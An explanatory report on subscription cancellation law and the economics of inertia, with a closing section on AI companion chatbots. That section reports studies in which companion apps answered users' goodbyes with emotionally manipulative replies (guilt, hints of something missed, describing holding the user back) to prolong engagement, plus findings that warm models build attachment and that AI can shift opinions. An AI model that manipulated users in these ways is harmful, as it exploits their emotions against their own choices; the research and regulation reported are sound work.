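New York City's rule took effect on 1 October 2026, the first of its kind from an American city. TechSpot reports that the rule covers gyms, streaming services, subscription boxes and free trials that become paid plans, and that customers must be able to cancel by the method they used to sign up. A business faces a penalty of $525 for a first violation and up to $3,500 for later ones, and may have to compensate customers. The city expects the rule to save residents between $21.5 million and $162.5 million a year. The top of that range is more than seven times the bottom, so the city is evidently very unsure how much people now pay because cancelling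 is hard.

### Amazon Prime's cancellation path

The FTC can act against companies that make subscriptions hard to cancel even without a specific rule, as it did in the biggest American subscription case. In June 2023 it sued Amazon, alleging that the company had enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and then made it hard for them to leave.

To cancel Prime, members had to complete a multi-step process that the company called "Iliad". The FTC described it as confusing and slow by design, according to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2025). One person who wrote to the commission about its 2024 rule complained of joining Prime with one click and then having to get through a "labyrinth" of links to cancel.

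A path like this needs no locked door. Suppose that in one year a million people try to cancel a $15-a-month subscription, and a few extra screens lead one in ten of them to give up and stay for three more months. The company earns

100,000 people × 3 months × $15 = $4.5 million

from those screens. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company might add steps that most customers get through. Each step on the way in, by contrast, risks losing a sale, so the company has every reason to remove it.

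The trial began on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, with $1 billion as a civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that Amazon admitted no guilt and said it works hard to make joining and cancelling clear and simple.

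The sum does not measure the harm from a slow exit, because it also settled the claims about enrolment. The most quoted evidence was about enrolment too. The FTC's statement on the settlement cited an internal remark that leading people into unwanted subscriptions was "an unspoken cancer". Refunds were also easier to get for people with enrolment complaints. PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers* explains that some customers who had joined through particular pages would get up to $51 automatically. People who had struggled to cancel might have to file a claim.

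Under the settlement, cancelling Prime must be as simple as signing up and use the same method. These are much the same two tests that the vacated rule would have set for everyone. Cancelling also "must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time consuming" (quoted in FOX 13 News, *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges*). The settlement lasts ten years, and an independent monitor will check that Amazon complies (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*). The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) points out that if the FTC issues a new rule, that rule's terms will replace the settlement's.

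This is a strong result for Prime members, but it took more than two years and a trial, and a smaller company that nobody sues can keep a similar cancellation process.

### Germany's cancellation button

Since July 2022, section 312k of the German Civil Code has required most businesses that sell ongoing paid contracts on a website to put a cancellation button there. The button must be labeled "cancel contracts here" or something equally clear. The remaining steps, including a second button and a confirmation from the business, are much the same as for the EU's newer withdrawal function, although the two serve different rights.

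A German official can check whether a company complies by looking for the button in its required form, without comparing how easy signing up and cancelling are. The duty also covers any contract that customers could have made on the site, so someone who signed up for one by telephone can cancel it online. American state attorneys general had asked the FTC to require this, but the 2024 rule did not.

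The penalty for a missing or defective button is also unusual, because the customer can then end the contract at any time without notice, even during a minimum term. Customers can use this right without waiting for a regulator, although it only helps those who know about it. If the button is there and works properly, the agreed notice period and minimum term still apply, so a German customer who presses it in the third month of a one-year gym contract may have to pay for the other nine.

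### What equal ease measures

The FTC's standard compares the effort of leaving with the effort of joining. Regulators can observe most of that effort by counting the screens, timing the phone call and checking whether a customer who joined on a website has to phone to leave.

If the rule required only that leaving be as easy as joining, a seller could comply by making both tedious. State attorneys general and trade groups raised this with the FTC, which answered that leaving would also have to be simple in its own right. Few sellers would want to make joining tedious anyway, because that drives customers away.

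The larger limitation is that the same effort can stop more people from leaving than from joining. Suppose joining a service and leaving it each take two minutes, which a customer would pay £2 to avoid. The customer joins because they expect to gain £20. Some months later they have mostly lost interest, and think leaving would make them about £1 better off over the coming month. If they look no further ahead than that, they stay, because avoiding the effort is worth more to them. For this customer to leave, leaving would have to be easier than joining, which the rule allowed but did not require.

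The standard also doesn't account for what a person loses by leaving. Someone who can join and leave the mood service with two clicks gives up nothing by joining, but may lose a year of conversations if they leave a year later. The FTC treated lost data as something a seller might reasonably warn customers about, and did not count it as part of the burden of cancelling.

Equal ease also does not address attachment. In the simple model of the buyer's decision, the rule limits exit friction and changes nothing else. Suppose two people pay £30 a month for the mood service, and each would value it at £20 without any attachment. The first is not attached. If cancelling means a long phone call that they would pay £12 to avoid, they put it off, because avoiding the call is worth more to them than the £10 they would save in the next month. With a two-click exit, they leave. The second has grown attached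 and now values the service at £35, so they would stay even if cancelling took no effort.

Like the buyer who grew attached to the pans, the second person may not need protecting. The equal-ease rule avoids that judgement, so it can apply to both a gym and a newspaper without anyone deciding which is better for people. But a company can comply fully with the rule while its product steadily makes users less willing to cancel.

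## Whether people leave subscriptions when leaving is easy

People may keep a subscription without being attached to it or even liking it. Suppose three people each pay £10 a month for a film service. One wants to leave but keeps putting off the phone call the company requires. Another has forgotten the subscription exists. The third watches a film most evenings and would sign up again. All three look like loyal customers in the company's accounts.

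People may keep a subscription because cancelling is a hassle, because they aren't paying attention to it, or because they want it. An easy-cancellation rule addresses only the first reason. If a company let subscribers cancel with a button instead of a phone call, those who had been putting off the call would probably leave, while the inattentive and the satisfied would carry on as before. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the FTC's website, the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain argues that the right remedy for unwanted subscriptions depends on why people don't cancel them.

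Billing records alone cannot separate these reasons, so economists have looked for settings that reveal whether subscribers still want what they are paying for.

### Gym members who kept paying

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. The clubs swiped a card at every visit, so their records showed how often members came as well as what they paid. Two of the clubs also sold ten-visit passes for $100, which members there could compare with their memberships.

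Some members paid at least $70 a month, without help from an employer, for a contract that renewed until they cancelled it. They went to the gym an average of 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost $17.27. Eighty percent of them would have saved money with the passes. Among those who joined early in the study, the average member spent $1,423 over the membership and could have saved $614 of it.

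Members who paid a high price per visit may still have wanted to stay. Some may have liked not having to count visits, or hoped that paying in advance would make them exercise. These explanations work less well for people who had stopped going. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. One in five waited at least four months. These figures cover only members who had paid no joining fee, so they were not staying to avoid paying a large fee to rejoin.

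The effort of cancelling can't plausibly explain such a long delay. Members had to cancel at the club or send a written note, which DellaVigna and Malmendier value at less than $15 of effort. Someone who pays $70 a month and no longer goes loses about $2.33 a day by waiting. It can be sensible to wait for a convenient day, but not for long. Suppose cancelling takes $10 worth of effort or less on one day in five. A member who acts on the first such day waits four days on average. A member who lets such a day pass must expect to save more effort than the wait costs in fees. They can save at most $10, so the expected wait is at most

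$10 ÷ $2.33 a day ≈ 4.3 days.

The actual wait was about 69 days. Effort alone could explain it only if cancelling felt as bad as losing $160, even on one of the easier days.

DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that people are overconfident about how much they will exercise and how soon they will cancel. In a small separate survey, gym users at a shopping mall expected to go 9.5 times in the next month, while members of the three clubs averaged 4.17 visits a month.

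An overconfident member may think about cancelling every week and always plan to do it the week after. This procrastination resembles inattention, but it also resembles friction, because it requires a task to put off, even a small one. People could press a cancel button on a phone as soon as they thought of leaving, so it might help more than the $15 estimate suggests, but we can't tell from the gym records whether it would.

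The clubs also sold an annual contract for the price of ten monthly payments, which expired unless the member signed up again. Members on this contract paid no more on average than they would have for passes. After fourteen months, people who had started on the monthly contract were 17 percent more likely to still be members than those who had started on the annual one, although they had paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time.

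Members chose their own contracts, so the two groups differed from the start. But annual members went to the gym about 10 percent more often in the early months, which should have made them more likely to stay. Annual members who renewed without a subsidy went about six times a month in their second year, while annual members as a whole went 4.4 times a month in their first. The expiry of annual contracts seems to have ended the memberships of people who had mostly stopped going.

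### When a new card forces a decision

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) had no data on how much customers used their subscriptions, so in *Selling Subscriptions* they looked at moments when a subscription would end if the customer did nothing. When a payment card expires or gets lost, the customer usually has to give the company the new card details. The service is no better or worse that month, so a sudden rise in customers leaving suggests that many had not been actively choosing to stay.

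Their data came from a large American card network and covered ten subscription services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. In a typical month, the share of original subscribers who remained fell by 2 percentage points. Around a card replacement, it fell by 8 points a month for two months. This larger drop appeared at all ten services and was about the same size whether customers had joined six, twelve or eighteen months earlier.

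Some customers might have moved the subscription to another card. But spending on groceries and petrol returned fully to its earlier level after the card was replaced, so people apparently kept using the account for everyday purchases.

Einav and colleagues built two models to estimate how much inertia raised sellers' revenue. In one, customers think about the subscription only in some months, and then cancel if it is worth less to them than its price. The model fitted best when customers paid attention in an average of 18 percent of months, ranging from under 5 percent at one service to about 50 percent at another. In this model, inattention raised revenue by an average of 87 percent compared with customers paying attention every month. At the service with the largest effect, customers stayed for 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 months under full attention.

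In the other model, customers pay attention every month but dislike the effort of cancelling or renewing, and inertia raises revenue by 120 percent on average. The two models fitted the data about equally well, because people who have been avoiding a phone call and people who have forgotten the subscription both stop subscribing when their card changes. The study is therefore much better evidence that inertia matters than of what causes it. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more, partly because nearly 90 percent of consumers in one survey had underestimated their spending on subscriptions.

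A customer who does not enter a new card number may still want the service. Entering the number takes effort, and people can put that off too. About 20 percent of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more started paying again during the 25-month study, although not all of them had stopped because of a new card. The inattention model assumes that every lapse at card replacement is a considered decision, so it may count some people who meant to stay as people who wanted to leave.

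Inertia raised revenue considerably more among the few customers who had ever used their card for a cash advance than among other customers. Cash advances are an expensive way to borrow, and economists take their use as a sign of low financial sophistication.

### A newspaper that changed the default

The revenue estimates from the card study assume that the same people would sign up whatever happened at renewal. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this in an experiment with about 1.4 million readers of a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, readers who reached the paywall saw an offer of a two-week or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. The experiment randomly gave readers either a trial that became a paid subscription unless they cancelled or one that ended unless they renewed. Everyone who accepted had to enter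 payment details, except in one group that the economists excluded because of a technical error. Prices after the trial were the same for both types.

Because the newspaper assigned the offers at random, each group began with about the same mix of keen and indifferent readers. Any later difference in subscriptions between the whole groups must come from the offer, not from how much people liked the newspaper.

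Readers noticed whether the trial would renew automatically, and 35 percent fewer subscribed during the trial period when it did. In the months after the trial, the automatic-renewal group still spent 20 to 38 percent more days subscribed, because many who had joined did not leave. That lead then shrank, and after about a year the group whose trials had simply ended was ahead. Over the whole period of about 20 months, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23 percent. It still earned the newspaper about 2.5 cents more for each reader who saw the offer, but by month sixteen that gain was no longer statistically significant.

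The newspaper's website records help distinguish people who kept a subscription out of inertia from those who kept it because they were satisfied. Of 182 people who took a two-week trial for €0.99 with automatic renewal, 85 still had a subscription in the two weeks after it ended, but only about half of them visited the website in that time. Of 475 people who took the same trial with automatic cancellation, 75 had a subscription afterwards, and 91 percent of them visited. The numbers are small and cover only two weeks, and different kinds of people may have accepted each offer. Still, subscribers who paid for those two weeks without visiting the website probably didn't stay because they were satisfied with the news.

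Miller and colleagues then used a model to study why people stayed. They estimated that about 46 percent of readers were inert, and that an inert reader who wanted to cancel had an 85 percent chance of failing to do so in any given month. The effort of cancelling was equivalent to a cost of only about €0.22, although readers had to cancel by phone, letter, email or contact form. This last estimate is imprecise, but even the top of its likely range is €0.76.

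These figures imply that an inert reader who wants to leave when the trial ends will on average pay for

0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7 unwanted months.

That comes to more than €140 at the regular price of €34.99 a month, with a discount for the first two months. A perfect cancel button would save this reader about 22 cents' worth of effort. It might also save some of the €140, because the model counts procrastination as well as forgetting as failure to act, and people may be less likely to put off an easier task.

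Very few people seem to have stayed because they grew attached to the newspaper. The extra subscribers gained through automatic renewal all left eventually, and only about 0.1 percent of people who took a four-week trial kept paying because the trial led them to value the newspaper enough. But anyone could already read ten articles a week for free, so people had less to learn from this trial than from a trial of something unfamiliar.

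The experiment also suggests that consumers are more aware of their own inertia than the gym study implies. Miller and colleagues estimate that about 92 percent of inert readers knew they were likely to forget or delay, and many of them avoided the automatic renewal for that reason. Both findings can be true, because the gym records include only people who joined and so miss anyone who foresaw the problem and stayed away. At the newspaper, people who did not foresee it made up a much larger share of those who accepted automatic renewal than of readers in general.

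### What happened when a gym chain made leaving easier

None of these studies directly tested the effect of making cancellation easier. The best test of an easy-cancellation law would compare cancellations before and after it took effect, in places with and without the law. No such study from 2025 or 2026 was found, though some may exist on Germany's cancellation button or on American state laws. Researchers will have more places to compare, because new or amended laws took effect in 2026 in states including Colorado, Connecticut, Maine, Maryland and Virginia, according to Skadden's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026).

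Planet Fitness, an American gym chain with 20.8 million members at the time, began letting members at all its US clubs cancel online in May 2025. More than 35 percent of its clubs had already offered this. In August the company told investors that cancellations were "slightly elevated" and were running "tens of basis points" above its original forecast (Planet Fitness' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025)). A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. If the excess was 30 basis points a month, which is only a guess, about 62,000 more members left each month than the company had expected.

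The forecast already allowed for some increase, so the full effect was probably larger. But cancellations also rose, though by less, at clubs that had introduced online cancellation earlier, so part of the increase may have had another cause, such as a change in the economy. The company said the effect is usually largest in the first couple of months and then shrinks, as one would expect if the people who use the button are mainly those who have been meaning to leave for some time.

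A year later there was no sign of a mass departure. About 3.8 percent of members left each month in the first quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Planet Fitness Q1 2026* (2026). In the second quarter 3.5 percent did, which the company described as the midpoint of its historical range of 3 to 4 percent (Planet Fitness (2026)).

These figures come from a company with reasons to reassure its investors. There was also no control group to separate the effect of easier cancellation from changes in prices, advertising and competition over the same period. Still, friction appears to have kept some members from leaving, and removing it does not appear to have emptied the gyms. The figures don't show how many of the remaining members wanted to be there and how many had forgotten that they belonged.

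### Ending the service unless the customer renews

Automatic cancellation ends a subscription on a set date unless the customer renews it, much as a doorstep sale under opt-in confirmation would lapse unless the buyer confirmed it. It has a larger effect than a shorter cancellation process because it changes what happens to customers who do nothing, including those who forget to cancel.

The default can also change what attentive people do. Let *v* be what the next month of a service is worth to a customer, minus its price, and let *c* be the effort of cancelling or renewing, measured in money. Under automatic renewal, an attentive customer who looks one month ahead stays if *v* > −*c*, so some people keep a service that is worth less to them than it costs. If cancelling takes no effort, they stay if *v* > 0. Under automatic cancellation, they stay only if *v* > *c*, so if renewing takes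 real effort, some people will lose a service they would rather have kept.

The table applies this to four customers of a service that costs £10 a month. Cancelling by phone takes £2 worth of effort, and cancelling with a click takes none.

| Customer | Renews, phone call to cancel | Renews, click to cancel | Ends, click to renew | Ends, phone call to renew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values it at £9 and is attentive | Stays | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
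| Values it at £4 and has forgotten it | Stays | Stays | Leaves | Leaves |
| Values it at £11 and is attentive | Stays | Stays | Stays | Leaves |
| Values it at £20 but misses the renewal date | Stays | Stays | Loses it until they notice | Loses it until they notice |

The cancel button helps only the customer who values the service at £9. Automatic cancellation also helps the customer who has forgotten about the service, but it can interrupt the service for people who wanted to keep it.

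The harm from an interruption depends on the service. In the newspaper experiment, people whose trial had ended could renew with one click, and the website prompted them when they next wanted to read. Someone who never came back to read probably lost little. A lapsed photo backup is more dangerous because the customer may not discover it until a hard drive breaks.

The effort of frequent renewals also adds up. If each renewal takes £2 worth of effort, a million satisfied customers would put in £24 million worth a year with monthly renewals and £4 million worth with renewals every six months. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring a decision every six months would remove 45 percent of the extra revenue companies get from inertia in their inattention model and 48 percent in their switching-cost model. Customers would therefore get nearly half the benefit of monthly decisions for a sixth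 of the effort. The estimate assumes that prices and sign-ups stay the same, but companies that lost this revenue might raise their prices.

Einav and colleagues also suggest requiring renewal only when an account has been dormant for some time. This would suit the film service, because the person who had forgotten it would stop paying and the one who watches most evenings would never have to do anything.

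Neither version would help a user attached to the mood service much. Someone who talks to it every evening never has a dormant account. If the subscription ended each month, they would see the renewal prompt that evening and could renew with one click.

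## How AI services change their users and resist their leaving

Researchers have now studied real people in a similar position to the hypothetical user who keeps renewing the mood service because they have grown attached to it. In several trials, volunteers talked to a chatbot almost every day for one to four weeks. The longest trials lasted twice the European withdrawal window. Other researchers have studied how companion apps reply when a user tries to end a conversation.

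### Less liking, more attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. The researchers recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census on age, gender and race, and paid them to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About nine in ten of those who started the conversations stayed to the end.

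The experiment varied how "relationship-seeking" the model was. Its replies ranged from formal and distant to warm, with jokes, emotional language and claims of personal experience. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations and could turn up or down. Each participant got one of five settings at random, so differences between the groups should come from the model's manner and not from participants' existing preferences for friendly chatbots. The main comparison is therefore between warm and cold chatbots, not between having a chatbot and having none.

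After the first conversation, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm models slightly less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. They found both kinds equally helpful.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and over the month this sadness was 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and somewhat faster with the warm models. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the AI. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and people can want more of something without liking it more, as in addiction. Kirk and colleagues think a mild form of this happened in their study.

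At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a second study who had talked to the AI only once, which implies that roughly 28 percent of that second group said goodbye. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between warm and cold models.

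Some participants' responses differed from the average. About 45 percent came to like the AI more and also felt sadder when conversations ended, as one would expect of satisfied customers. Another 23 percent wanted it more while liking it less. Giving people a warm model instead of a cold one led to about one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if they also discussed emotional subjects. Some of the 23 percent probably showed the pattern by chance, since each person's trend in sadness is based on only four weekly answers.

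### What has changed by day fourteen

A fourteen-day window would close after about the tenth weekday conversation. The warm models lost 0.17 points of engagement per conversation and the cold ones gained 0.19, so if the trend was steady, the warm models' lead at that point was

11 − 9 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 7.8 points.

Someone deciding on day fourteen would therefore still find the warm model clearly more engaging, and more than half of the decline would come after the deadline.

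The attachment started sooner. By a similar rough calculation, the gap in sadness between warm and cold models was nearly 5 points by the end of the first week and a little over 7 by the end of the fourth. People also decided within the first week whether the AI was more a friend or a tool. Users of the warm models rated it 14 points closer to "friend" than users of the cold models did, and this changed little afterwards.

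However, most of the rise in sadness across the groups came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. People may not notice how attached they are to something until they face losing it. If so, a user with no plans to leave could honestly say on day thirteen that they are not attached.

These effects are modest. A difference of 6 points out of 100 would not make most people keep a subscription they were about to cancel, though the trial did not test this because participants were paid for their time. The model was also much smaller than the leading ones of 2025, and newer products may affect people more or less.

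Both liking and attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting, 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the warmest setting put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 existing models on the same scale, and the median 2025 model scored about 0.3. A company could therefore get fairly close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment with an ordinary assistant, without designing a companion.

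### Whether the users were better or worse off

After four weeks, users of warm and cold models scored equally well on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact, which makes it harder to argue that users need protection from warm models. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm model, though this effect also shrank over the month. Participants assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed government policy, but the difference of 0.06 standard deviations is too small for any one person to notice.

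*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, by text or in one of two voices, for personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The trial detected no significant effect of these assignments on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how four weeks of use compares with none.

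In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games as a control. Overall, the chatbot did not significantly affect people's social health or relationships. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect, and the average may hide differences between people. Those who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their relationships with family and friends more.

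There is also some evidence of benefit. In the week-long study *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who sent the chatbot more messages had a larger fall in loneliness, although the number of words they wrote was not clearly related to the change. Fang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for heavier use in their four-week trial. Perhaps the benefit comes early and then fades, as the lift in mood did with the warm models, but neither study assigned people to heavy or light use.

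An attached user who says the product has done them no harm may therefore well be right, but a claim that it is doing them good may be less likely to be true, at least after the first week or two. Half an hour an evening is also time they could have spent on something else, and these questionnaires measure that loss only if it makes people feel worse.

### Opinions, habits and values

A service can also change what its users believe. In the experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), British adults exchanged two to ten messages with an AI model instructed to change their mind on a political issue. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved their opinions 2.9 points, or 41 percent, further than a written message from the same model, which implies a total shift of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36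 and 42 percent of the effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

This is much slower than the fading assumed for the salesman with the pans, whose influence had a fading time of three days. If the AI's influence faded at a constant rate, its fading time was

30 ÷ ln(1/0.36) ≈ 29 days to 30 ÷ ln(1/0.42) ≈ 35 days,

and about two-thirds of it would still be there when a fourteen-day window closed. The follow-up took place only once, though, so the real path is unknown. Most of the effect may have gone within days and the rest may last for years, in which case a somewhat longer window would make little difference.

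Some opinions seem to return to normal much faster. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a test on more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. AI voice conversations shifted their hypothetical party preferences about 65 percent as much as conversations with a human did. A week later, the effect was only 0.8 percent. People probably hold a party preference more firmly than a view on a single policy, and they hear arguments about parties all the time.

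In both of these tests, the AI was supposed to persuade people. Kirk and colleagues also found a change in a belief that the conversations were not about. After a month with a warm model, participants agreed about 5 points more that AI systems in general are conscious and have feelings, although most still did not believe it. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later. Users of a mood service could similarly become more inclined to believe that it is conscious and has feelings, and that might affect how they feel about deleting it.

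The trials provide less evidence about habits, because the researchers told people when to talk to the chatbot and paid them for it. After a month with a warm model, people's reported intention to seek AI companionship was about 6 points higher, while a single conversation again made no detectable difference. The trial does not show how many people acted on that intention. Surveys cannot settle the matter either. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20 percent said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people, but some of them may have disliked talking to people before they tried a chatbot.

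None of these trials measured a change in values, meaning what a person thinks matters in life. A person can want a chatbot's company more each week and still think that friends matter more. The user who said on the first day that they would want to stop if they began staying in to talk to the mood service may still agree on day thirteen, but stay in anyway. Or they may now think that evenings with the service are as good as evenings with friends. They would keep the subscription in both cases, but their values would have changed only in the second, and the existing evidence doesn't show how common either case is.

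### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 12 to 23 percent of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the very long ones. When users say goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to leave and still has time to send one more message.

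The researchers tested how six companion apps respond to a user's goodbye. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which another AI model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then announced that it was leaving. Two people then judged whether the chatbot's reply was emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The overall rate was 37.4 percent without Flourish and 31 percent with it.

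To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
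|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Suggests the chatbot will suffer | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

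The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

Every tactic kept people longer than a plain farewell did. The most effective was a mild hint, in which the chatbot said there was one more thing it wanted to say. People stayed out of curiosity, and few objected. More people pushed back when the chatbot claimed to need them or described grabbing them by the arm. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed under any of the tactics.

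The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent they replied politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. Dissatisfied buyers in the 1981 American survey likewise said they had not acted because they did not want to offend the salesperson.

The experiment measured how people leave a conversation, not a subscription. An extra minute and a half is a small delay, and it does not show that anyone paid for another month. The tactics may also drive customers away. In a later experiment, they made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others, particularly when the language was needy or coercive. A company that tracked only the length of conversations could miss this effect.

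It is also unclear whether the companies wanted these replies. A chatbot that plays romantic or dramatic characters may produce them because similar lines are common in fiction, and a company that trains its model to prolong conversations may cause them without intending to. The result for Flourish suggests that a company can avoid them, at least in a product built for wellbeing.

### Users who oppose a reversal

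When a company withdraws an AI product, some users try to stop it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company let paying subscribers use the older model again. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

The protests show that some people valued GPT-4o a great deal and did not see a newer model as a substitute, but not that their attachment was harmful. People might sign the same petition because the old model had helped them through a bad year, because they had built their work around it, or because they could no longer get through an evening without it. The protesters were also not a random sample of users, since those who were relieved or indifferent had little reason to protest.

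The users' distress at losing GPT-4o also doesn't show whether their attachment to it was a mistake. People grieve for good things as well as bad ones, and a smoker who has just run out of cigarettes will also want them back. It would be more informative to ask the same users a few months later whether they would return to GPT-4o if they could. If most of them felt relieved to be without it, that would suggest that their earlier wish to keep it came partly from using it. If they still missed it for reasons they could explain, it would be harder to call the attachment a mistake.

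Similar reactions have followed other withdrawals. De Freitas and colleagues note that Replika users described something like grief when the company removed erotic roleplay from the app. In China, users protested about losing their chat histories after ByteDance and Alibaba announced in July 2026 that they would disable the custom characters people had created in the apps Doubao and Qwen (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Doubao gave people until 15 October to view their data in the app. Qwen's users were to lose their settings and previous conversations with the characters.

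The companies ended these services just before new Chinese rules on emotional dependence took effect. Rules meant to protect people from becoming too attached to a chatbot therefore led, at least indirectly, to a sudden separation for people who already were. For someone who had talked to the same character every night for a year, losing the character did not undo whatever effects those conversations had had.

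### Laws on leaving an AI companion

China's rules are the most detailed on how users leave. They have been in force since 15 July 2026 and apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not to customer service, work or study tools that don't do this. Latham &amp; Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties:

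- **Leaving a conversation.** The company must offer a convenient way out, such as a button, a voice command or a keyword. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, and the company may not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation.
- **Reminders.** The company must remind users how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, a pop-up must point out that the content comes from an AI.
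- **Design.** The company may not aim to replace users' social lives or make them addicted, and may not flatter them into a dependence that damages their real relationships.
- **Records and closure.** Users must be able to copy and delete their chat histories. A company that closes a service must tell users in advance, or publish a notice promptly if it cannot.

The first duty applies directly to the goodbye tactics. A chatbot would probably break the rule if it answered a farewell by hinting at a secret or pleading with the user to stay, but it could still say a plain "take care".

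The two-hour reminder fits the trials' findings less well. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became more attached to warm models after using them for five to ten minutes a day, so they would never have seen the reminder. Someone who talks to the mood service for half an hour each evening wouldn't see it either. The pop-up for dependent users could reach them, but only if the company detects the dependence, and a company earns more from users who are hard to classify as dependent. Fines for serious breaches normally reach only 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if someone's life or health suffers. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is probably the more serious threat.

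The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation of the measures (2026). None of the 32 articles gives users a period in which to withdraw from the contract and get a refund. The rule on leaving lets users end a conversation but does not cover refunds of monthly fees.

The two American state laws on AI companions also rely on disclosure and reminders. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Both laws require companies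 to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. As enacted, neither law includes a withdrawal window or regulates how a chatbot may respond when a user says goodbye.

A reminder that the chatbot is not human may also do little for many adults, because people can miss a chatbot even when they know what it is. Most participants in the British trial did not believe that AI is conscious, and on average they still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but the warm models made them sadder when a conversation ended.

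The main development in the European Union is still only a proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Published on 11 November, it would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. The Commission's reasons for acting include risks to consumers' mental and physical wellbeing as well as their economic interests. The act would introduce nearly twenty fairly specific new duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. A separate proposal in the same package would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which contains the withdrawal right.

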